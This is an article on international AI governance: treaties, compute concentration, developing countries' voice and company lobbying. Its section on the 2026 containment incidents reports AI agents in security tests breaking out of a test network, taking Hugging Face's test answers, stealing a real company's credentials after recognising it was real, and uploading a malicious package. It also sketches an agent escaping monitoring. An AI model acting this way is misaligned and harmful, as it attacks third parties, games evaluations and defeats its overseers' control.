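# International coordination on AI safety: who writes the rules, and whether dangerous AI can be limited by treaty

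## Why AI safety is treated as an international problem

International coordination on AI safety is the attempt by governments, companies and international bodies to agree on common rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, it has produced summits, joint statements, company pledges, technical standards and a scientific panel at the United Nations, but no binding international limit on how capable a model may become or how a developer may train it.

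Any state can regulate the developers on its own territory, and some do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and reports three reasons why researchers want international agreements as well. Harm from AI spreads beyond the developer's country. The hardware supply chain runs through several countries, so checking compliance requires their cooperation. Competing states may also neglect safety for fear of falling behind. This last reason is the strongest argument for a treaty, because a country can partly protect itself against harm from abroad, for example by repairing the software that runs its power grid, but no domestic law can slow down a foreign rival.

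### Three dangers that cross borders

Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to do harm on a very large scale, for instance with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

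Safeguards of this kind work only while the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output), run it and modify it. If a company in one country publishes such a model, a group in another country can copy it, train it a little further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and run it on its own machines, where the company cannot monitor its use. The company cannot recall the file, and its home country's laws do not apply to the group.

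Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It could begin with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent might exploit a security flaw because that is the shortest way to its goal, and escape the network where its developer can monitor it. If it then spread to rented or stolen servers in several countries, no single government could order them all shut down. Testing may not give warning in time, because models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, based on evidence up to December 2025.

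The remaining danger is concentration of power, which can arise without a malicious group or a malfunction. A few companies or governments could gain lasting power over everyone else by owning the systems others depend on. If a country's hospitals and ministries run on a foreign model in a foreign data centre, the supplier or its government can threaten to cut them off. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists this coercive power among the drawbacks of dependence, and warns that concentrated AI capability could also help authoritarian rule and weaken democratic accountability.

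The remedies for these dangers conflict. Keeping a model's weights secret makes misuse harder to carry out and easier to trace, but open weights let a poorer country keep sensitive data at home and use a model that no foreign company can switch off. Governments can therefore want opposite rules on releasing weights, depending on whether they worry more about bioweapons or about dependence on foreign companies.

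### The containment incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, concern about losing control of AI was based largely on laboratory studies and theory. Then two leading developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, gave its account on 21 July. It had been testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had weakened their training to refuse and left off the usual filters for the test. The test machines had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary server. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might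 hold the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its live database. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. The models did not have to escape their test environment, because a misconfiguration had left the internet open to them. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access and that everything around them was a simulation. One model took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. Another uploaded a malicious package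 to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The open connection and the false instructions support that view. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the model that kept attacking a company it had identified as real does not fit that view well. OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to configuration, because its models broke through the barrier.

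Neither case meets the definition of loss of control, though both show its early steps on real networks. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems, and in Anthropic's incidents no model copied itself elsewhere or tried to escape, so the company could still switch the models off. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic itself found them only in its later review. All the incidents took place before release, during the developers' own testing, so a law that applies only once a model is on the market would not have covered them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, yet the bill has a similar gap, because it requires companies to report incidents only when they happen outside structured testing.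 The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days.

More pressure followed in August, when Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. By 23 September the heads of both companies were briefing the United Nations Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told it that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

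Experts disagree about how large the risks are. At the same Security Council meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations panel, said that "the dangers are real and imminent." In July he had made the weaker claim that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The lack of a guarantee is a reason for caution, but it does not mean that such harm will happen.

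*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes a less alarmed position. Chinese and foreign experts and companies prepared it for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. It ranks crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they already do harm. It says the possible triggers of catastrophic risks "remain insufficiently understood", but it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the option to shut a system down. The two positions therefore differ more on urgency than on precautions. Someone who shares Bengio's view will want limits before the evidence is complete, while someone who shares the conference's view can reasonably start with common tests and incident reports.

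### Where frontier AI is built, and from what

Frontier AI comes from very few places. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable AI models released in 2025 by institutions in the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms made 91% of them. Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. These shares are estimates because the count omits secret clusters.

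The reason lies in how developers make a model. In a training run, computers process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's parameters step by step so that its errors shrink. The computing power that this takes, and that running the finished model takes, goes by the name of compute. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. (Elsewhere the same letters often stand for operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and not the size of a job.)

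The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round number for illustration, would need about 3,200 years to do that many alone. Twenty thousand such chips working together would need about two months. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers buy chips that do many calculations in parallel, link them in data centres and supply them with large amounts of electricity. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

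Only a few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them, and TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on ASML, in Europe, for the machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. According to the United Nations panel, one company holds 80% or more of the world market at each of these steps. The three largest suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, together hold more than 60% of that market.

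These bottlenecks could make rules enforceable, because governments can find large clusters of chips, count them and keep them from a buyer, whereas nobody can inspect an algorithm in a researcher's head. Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals therefore set a threshold, the level at which a rule applies, in training compute. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. But the measure is becoming somewhat less reliable. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after the main training run and from letting them compute for longer when they answer, and a count of FLOP in the main run misses both.

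### Declarations, standards and treaties

States that want common rules can choose between instruments of very different legal force. A declaration is a joint political statement that creates no legal duties. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI.

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or manage something. Companies usually follow it by choice, unless a law or contract requires them to.

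A binding agreement is a treaty that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Some treaties are framework conventions, which set goals and create institutions but leave specific duties to later protocols.

A treaty takes effect in stages. Once negotiators have settled the text, governments sign it. For most large treaties, signing shows that a state supports the treaty and intends to join, but doesn't yet oblige it to carry out the terms. The state formally accepts those duties later by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. Until then, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. The duties begin to bind the states that have ratified when the treaty enters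 into force, which happens once the condition set in its text is met.

The ratification requirement can determine whether a treaty ever takes effect. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 2024 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on what models can do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states on a list. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Drafters of a treaty on frontier AI would face the same difficulty. A low threshold could let the treaty take effect without the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, but requiring both to ratify would let either block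 it.

Drafters also have to decide whom the treaty restrains. A non-proliferation treaty aims to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, recognised five states that had already tested nuclear weapons, and the other parties promised not to acquire any. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead bans biological weapons for every party.

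Non-proliferation of AI would keep advanced chips or model weights from new holders, mainly through export controls (laws that require permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad), while American and Chinese companies continued to train larger models. A limit that binds everyone would stop those companies too. Non-proliferation is a plausible answer to misuse by newcomers, but it would not have prevented the break-ins that came to light in July, which involved models belonging to two leading American developers. It would also make the concentration of power worse by keeping others from catching up with the states and companies already ahead.

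## How inequality between countries affects who writes AI rules

The countries that own most of the chips also have the most say over AI rules. Money gives them this influence indirectly, by paying for computers that experts come to work with and new experts train on. These experts then staff the delegations that draft the rules, and governments with few experts of their own tend to adopt those rules. This explains much of the difference in influence between countries, but some have more influence than it would predict, and China arguably has less.

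### Who has the compute and the capital

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates national shares of compute mainly from customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China owns about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful, partly because of American export controls.

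Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of US economic output. Worldwide spending on data centres is almost $1 trillion.

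The United States received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment in 2025, or 83%. China received $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom $5.9 billion. The Next Web (2026) reports that California alone received $218 billion. These figures exclude government money, so they understate China's total investment. China still produced more than half as many notable models as the United States that year.

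Poorer countries often lack the steady electricity, cooling and maintenance staff that a data centre must have before it can use chips. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total. Some rich countries also lag in AI computing. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in AI clusters as of May 2025, although they have long been among the leaders in scientific supercomputing.

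### From computers to the drafting table

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Chinasa Okolo, who founded the research organisation Technecultura, and the lawyer Mubarak Raji describe what limits AI expertise in low- and middle-income countries, beginning with schools. An estimated 70% of children in these countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Universities there increasingly teach AI, but many lack advanced computers, current courses and specialised staff. Graduates who still become experts can earn more and use better equipment abroad, so their home countries lose people who might have advised a ministry or taught the next group of students.

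The United States has gained most from this migration and has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. That advantage may not last. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.

Governments also learn from the companies they regulate. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, point out that officials in countries without a domestic AI industry have little first-hand knowledge of how systems fail or what compliance costs. This puts them at a disadvantage in negotiations. Suppose a draft treaty requires models trained with more than a certain amount of compute to be tested for dangerous biological knowledge. A delegation whose government has run such tests can propose and defend the compute threshold and define a pass, while one without that experience can accept the text, reject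 it or ask for more time. Its few officials may also have to cover several other meetings that week.

Attendance is therefore a poor measure of influence. Okolo and Raji object to the practice of asking developing countries to sign agreements that others have already drafted. Their evidence includes an exception. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but none of the five had signed it by July 2025.

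Cai and Guan also note that developing countries have the most voice in the United Nations General Assembly, where every state has one vote but resolutions on AI are not binding, and the least in export control arrangements, bilateral technology deals and the committees that write technical standards, all of which have more practical effect.

### The 118 countries outside

The best-known measure of exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, chose seven AI initiatives from outside the United Nations and checked which of the 193 member states had joined each one. The sample consisted of:

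- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a ministers' statement by the G7, a club of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

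Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 consisted of 48 of the 54 states in Africa, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1 of the 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the Western European and allied group had joined at least one.

The count of 118 countries in none of the seven initiatives is more informative than the count of seven countries in all of them. Those seven are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the G7. Since the sample includes a G7 statement, no other country could have been in all seven initiatives. But a country needed to join only one initiative to stay out of the 118, and some were open to countries outside the group that created them. Egypt and Peru, for example, adhere to the OECD principles without belonging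 to the OECD.

Compute does not fully explain a country's influence over AI rules. Germany, Japan and France own few of the world's AI chips but have seats in every club counted, while China, second in compute, does not. Old alliances and institutions evidently matter too. Still, most of the 118 excluded countries rank low in AI capability. Draft slides by the advisory body, available from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, place only nine of them among the top 60 AI nations.

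The figure describes 2024. More countries now take part in the talks, but mainly in forums that cannot bind anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gave every member state a forum. India hosted the following AI summit, in New Delhi. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, though the advisory body would not count it because its method excludes regional texts.

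### How large markets export their rules

A country can also shape foreign rules without negotiating. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the Union, wherever they are based. A foreign company will apply the European rules everywhere if that costs less than maintaining two versions of its product. It then has a reason to ask its own government for similar rules, so that competitors at home bear the same costs. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European regulation the Brussels Effect.

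The effect is weaker where a company can separate its markets cheaply. A developer is unlikely to train a frontier model twice, so any legal requirement that changes the training may also benefit users in other countries. But the developer can write documentation only for European regulators, or release a feature later in Europe than elsewhere.

Okolo and Raji find many signs of European influence in Latin American bills. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Chile's bill uses almost the same four levels, and Mexico's uses three. Brazil's bill distinguishes excessive from high risk and requires an assessment before a system goes on the market. All three were still bills in mid-2025.

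Resemblance does not prove market pressure, however, because a legislature may copy a foreign law that it admires, or copy one because it has too few lawyers to write its own. Cai and Guan mention that countries may want market access or European development money, but also that a clear, respected template is appealing. Some regional bodies have departed from the European model. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) borrowed the idea of risk levels but made its guide voluntary. The African Union's strategy uses its own categories, including electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of indigenous knowledge. So far, the evidence that Europe has influenced drafts is stronger than the evidence that the AI Act is being adopted worldwide.

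A small government saves years of work by borrowing rules written elsewhere. But Cai and Guan warn that these rules may impose compliance costs before the country has any AI industry to bear them. Okolo and Raji cite critics who doubt that poorer states can enforce rules designed for European regulators.

The United States and China export rules by other routes. The United States exerts influence through cloud services, access to models, technical standards and permission to buy chips, while China does so through data centres and open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Many governments combine a European-style data law with an American cloud service and Chinese-built infrastructure, and their regulators then have to make the three fit together.

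### Why developing countries do not negotiate as one

Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe the position of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) in terms of four asymmetries: in infrastructure, in capital and models, in regulatory spillover from large markets, and in influence in multilateral bodies. A lack of infrastructure and capital limits what a country can do. Spillover then puts pressure on it to adopt particular rules, and a country with good access to multilateral forums can resist that pressure better than an equally poor country without it.

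Because these handicaps fall unevenly, the countries of the Global South want different things. Cai and Guan sort them into four types:

| Type | Examples | Capability | Main aim in AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda | Low to medium | Better farming, health, education and public services |
| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Medium | Flexibility among foreign rules, through regional guidelines |
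| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Medium to high | Their own infrastructure and a say in global rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Weak | Outside support and ready-made rules |

A limit on frontier AI would affect these groups very differently. The United Arab Emirates is investing heavily to become a regional AI hub and could lose a great deal from a cap on large computing clusters. Fiji would give up almost nothing, but it might reasonably question whether such a treaty is worth its diplomats' time. Cai and Guan observe that many developing countries need AI governance most urgently for matters such as early warnings for farmers and digital identity, and that catastrophic risks from frontier models are a much lower priority for them.

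Cai and Guan consider a united "third pole" beside the great powers unlikely in the near term because the gaps in capability are too wide, some governments depend on American suppliers while others depend on Chinese ones, and their preferences on regulation conflict. They see cooperation on single issues, such as affordable compute or datasets in local languages, as more realistic, though most of it has so far produced unfunded declarations and working groups.

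Their classification needs some caution because it covers about 22 countries and regions, out of more than 150 economies in the Global South, and the capability levels are partly estimates. Cai and Guan are also based at a Chinese university and describe China's diplomatic initiatives more warmly than American policy, although they mention the risk of depending on Chinese technology. The central point about diverging interests does not depend on these details, since India and Fiji clearly differ.

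Cai and Guan disagree with Okolo and Raji about the remedy. Okolo and Raji write about the "Global Majority", a term that overlaps with the Global South but also refers to a shared experience of marginalisation. They want rotating leadership in international forums, regional centres of expertise in cities such as Nairobi and Jakarta, and money for delegates to travel and do research. Cai and Guan put technical capability first, because a delegate who cannot evaluate a model gains little from a seat. They are probably right in the long run, but building that capability takes many years. Paying for advisers and travel is the more useful first step because governments are drafting rules now.

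### What they asked for in July 2026

The first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, gave developing countries an occasion to put their demands together. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone." The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes seven requests:

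- control over national data used for training AI, and a fair share of the benefits
- finance for infrastructure, including the proposed Global Fund on AI
- partnerships to build skills and institutions
- mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology
- support for open-source AI
- national rules that work together without being identical
- a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and methods of evaluation

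Two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, set out their demands in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation. They asked governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law under which all states share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. They also called for publicly owned compute open to researchers in developing countries, data-flow rules that respect each country's development needs, and an end to what they call AI extractivism, by which they mean that poorer communities supply labour, minerals, energy and water for AI without a share in its power or benefits.

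The Southern civil society networks want binding rules. They asked governments everywhere to suspend the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights, including spyware and autonomous weapons, and to adopt a proposed United Nations treaty on the conduct of transnational corporations. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) contrasts American deregulation with China's offer of global collaboration as background to these demands.

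Neither the South Centre nor the networks asked for a limit on model capabilities. Some of their requests, such as support for open-source AI and compulsory technology transfer, could make such a limit harder to enforce. Negotiators could reduce the conflict by treating ordinary models for farming or translation differently from frontier models, but they would first have to agree on how to distinguish the two.

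### Whether a few states are enough

If only a few states can build frontier AI, perhaps only those few need to agree. The United States and China have received more than four fifths of recent AI compute, and their companies make almost all the leading models. A limit that both accepted would cover most frontier training from the start. Adding 190 more parties would give each one a chance to demand concessions or weaken the text, and it would slow the talks, which is a serious concern for anyone who thinks the danger is near.

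Supporters of wide participation reply first that such a pact would lack legitimacy. The advisory body holds that equity requires more voices in decisions about a technology that affects everyone. The strength of this objection depends on whom the pact restrains. If Washington and Beijing limit only their own companies, countries such as Kenya lose little, and their absence is a weak reason to delay. If the two governments agree to keep advanced chips from everyone else, they restrict countries that never consented, and the objection is strong.

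Exposure to harm also gives outside countries good grounds for demanding warnings and a voice. In August 2025, American models drew some 93% of visits to the major language-model sites worldwide, according to an analysis by the think tank RAND that Lean cites. The people who use these systems, or suffer from their misuse, live everywhere, and poorer countries have less money to repair damaged networks. This exposure does not show that a treaty must wait for outside countries to sign, because a country with weak defences may gain the most from a quick deal between the two powers.

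The need for wide compliance is the strongest reply to the objection, because two states cannot enforce a limit alone. Chips already pass through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling, though trade statistics alone cannot prove it. A company facing a limit at home might also move its training to a country with spare money and electricity that has not joined the agreement.

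The number of states able to build dangerous models may also grow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Similar scores on several benchmarks do not make the two models equally capable, but the trend toward smaller, capable models weakens any plan that relies on frontier AI staying expensive.

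Even so, at the start, wide compliance requires only the states that make chips, ship them or could host large data centres, not all 193 members of the United Nations. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) examines the positions of 47 countries and territories in the AI supply chain, which gives a rough idea of how many might matter. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting a factory does not by itself give a government control over it. Vietnam's territory, for instance, has four recorded positions in the chain, but Vietnamese companies have only one.

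A limit could therefore begin with the United States and China, as long as the main supplier, transit and host countries joined soon afterwards. Those countries would have something to bargain with. Malaysia, for example, could offer stricter customs checks in return for access to compute, while a small island state with no chips, ports or data centres that matter to the trade could only appeal to fairness.

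## How AI companies influence the rules that govern them

Companies own most of the computing power behind frontier AI and know more than any government about what their models can do. Regulators need information from them, and legislators borrow from the companies' own safety policies. Companies also lobby, and they speak at meetings where most governments and nearly all citizens have no seat.

### Information that regulators lack

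A government that wants to know what a frontier model did during a test usually has to ask the company that ran the test. The developer has the logs, the model's weights and the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Much of what the world knows about the break-ins of 2026 therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Australia's prime minister announced on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website about three months earlier, in June, according to a Reuters report on the Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu.

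Victims have some evidence of their own. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. But a victim's logs cannot show how the developer trained the agents, what instructions it gave them, or whether they had done the same thing in other tests.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. A company may replace a model several times in the two years a regulator spends learning to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has reduced the government's dependence on AI companies by testing models itself, but it still relies largely on their cooperation for access before release.

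### From company policy to legal duty

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels according to the dangers that tests reveal and requires stronger protections at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the protections. ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, helped develop the idea.

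In May 2024, 16 companies made a similar promise at the Seoul summit when they accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Many more companies had now made the promise, but each could choose its own thresholds and nobody could penalise a company for breaking it.

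The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, made the promise almost legally binding. Its safety and security chapter requires a company to decide in advance which risks it will accept, and to continue developing or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is a recognised way to show that they do. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show this by other means.

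California wrote less of the promise into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds and protections. The legislature noted in the act that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that some reported too little. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act lets each company choose its own thresholds and contains no general duty to stop.

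The difference became important in February 2026, when Anthropic removed from its own policy the unconditional promise to pause. It argued that stopping would do little good if competitors carried on. California law allows such a change if the company publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company that has signed the European code must still stop when it finds the risks unacceptable, although it has considerable freedom to define what is acceptable.

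### Lobbying over the text

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, is an unusually clear example of a company's request changing a bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its first versions would have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. In July 2024, Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to remove both provisions. In August, Wiener removed the agency and most of the power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

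OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Companies had made similar arguments, but so had some academics and members of Congress, so the veto cannot be attributed to company lobbying alone. The amendments are better evidence of influence, because Anthropic had already requested much the same changes in its letter.

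OpenAI had more success lobbying the European Union. In 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, even if customers could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged the US Senate to license powerful models. The final AI Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It sets separate rules for them, with extra duties for the most capable.

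Large companies can afford far more lobbying than small ones. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent more than $24 million lobbying in Washington on all subjects in 2024. OpenAI spent $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, and Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, spent $230,000. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the largest model providers had dedicated workshops with the drafters of the European code, while civil society groups had much less access. Company engineers also sit on the committees that write technical standards.

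The AI industry lobbies for different positions on regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

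### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, company heads spoke at a meeting of the United Nations Security Council, where only 15 of the 193 UN member states have a seat. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the dangers of increasingly capable AI systems. France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

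Four people briefed the Council before its members spoke. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gives the planned order as Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, with the last two speaking remotely. Their requests, as recorded mainly in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped on incident reporting but differed on much else:

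| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements that promote AI which is safe by design; licensing of frontier AI |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing newly found threats |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements that every country can support; ways for states to evaluate models and verify commitments; common tests and a system for notifying serious incidents |
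| Delangue | Disclosure rules, such as compulsory sharing of the full record of an agent's actions; wider use of open-source AI |

The call for licensing comes from Stanciuc's account of the meeting. Bengio was also the only one of the four to accuse the developers directly. He told the Council that the race "is the product of choices" and that companies could slow down if they wanted to, although the companies say competition prevents them from doing so.

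Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Few governments could object, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. The ban would therefore add little unless it required states to keep private groups from getting dangerous help from AI, and Amodei's second proposal gave states a way to check compliance. None of the three proposals would cap what a model may do. Earlier that month, Amodei had called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it.

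Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Such a rule would be much more demanding if a regulator judged the evidence than if the company did.

No Chinese company was among the four briefers. The day before the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other Chinese developers had been invited. Reuters' sources expected DeepSeek to speak, though without its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and one warned that the plan could change. After the meeting, a Chinese state news report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, named the four invited speakers as Bengio and the chief executives of the three American companies. It gave no reason for the Chinese companies' absence. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke and called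 for equal attention to development and security.

The companies' access did not win over the US government, the one that matters most to them. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, report that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected both a pause and any new global governance structure. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to remain between governments. The proposal for incident notification was not new, since the US Treasury secretary had already said that Washington and Beijing were discussing one.

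Civil society groups have less access than the companies. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, organisers did not allow them to attend on the day when the Indian prime minister addressed heads of state and senior executives. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, acknowledge that India gave these groups more room elsewhere on the programme. They describe a "participation paradox" in which civil society groups speak on more panels but still have little part in setting agendas or making decisions.

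### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

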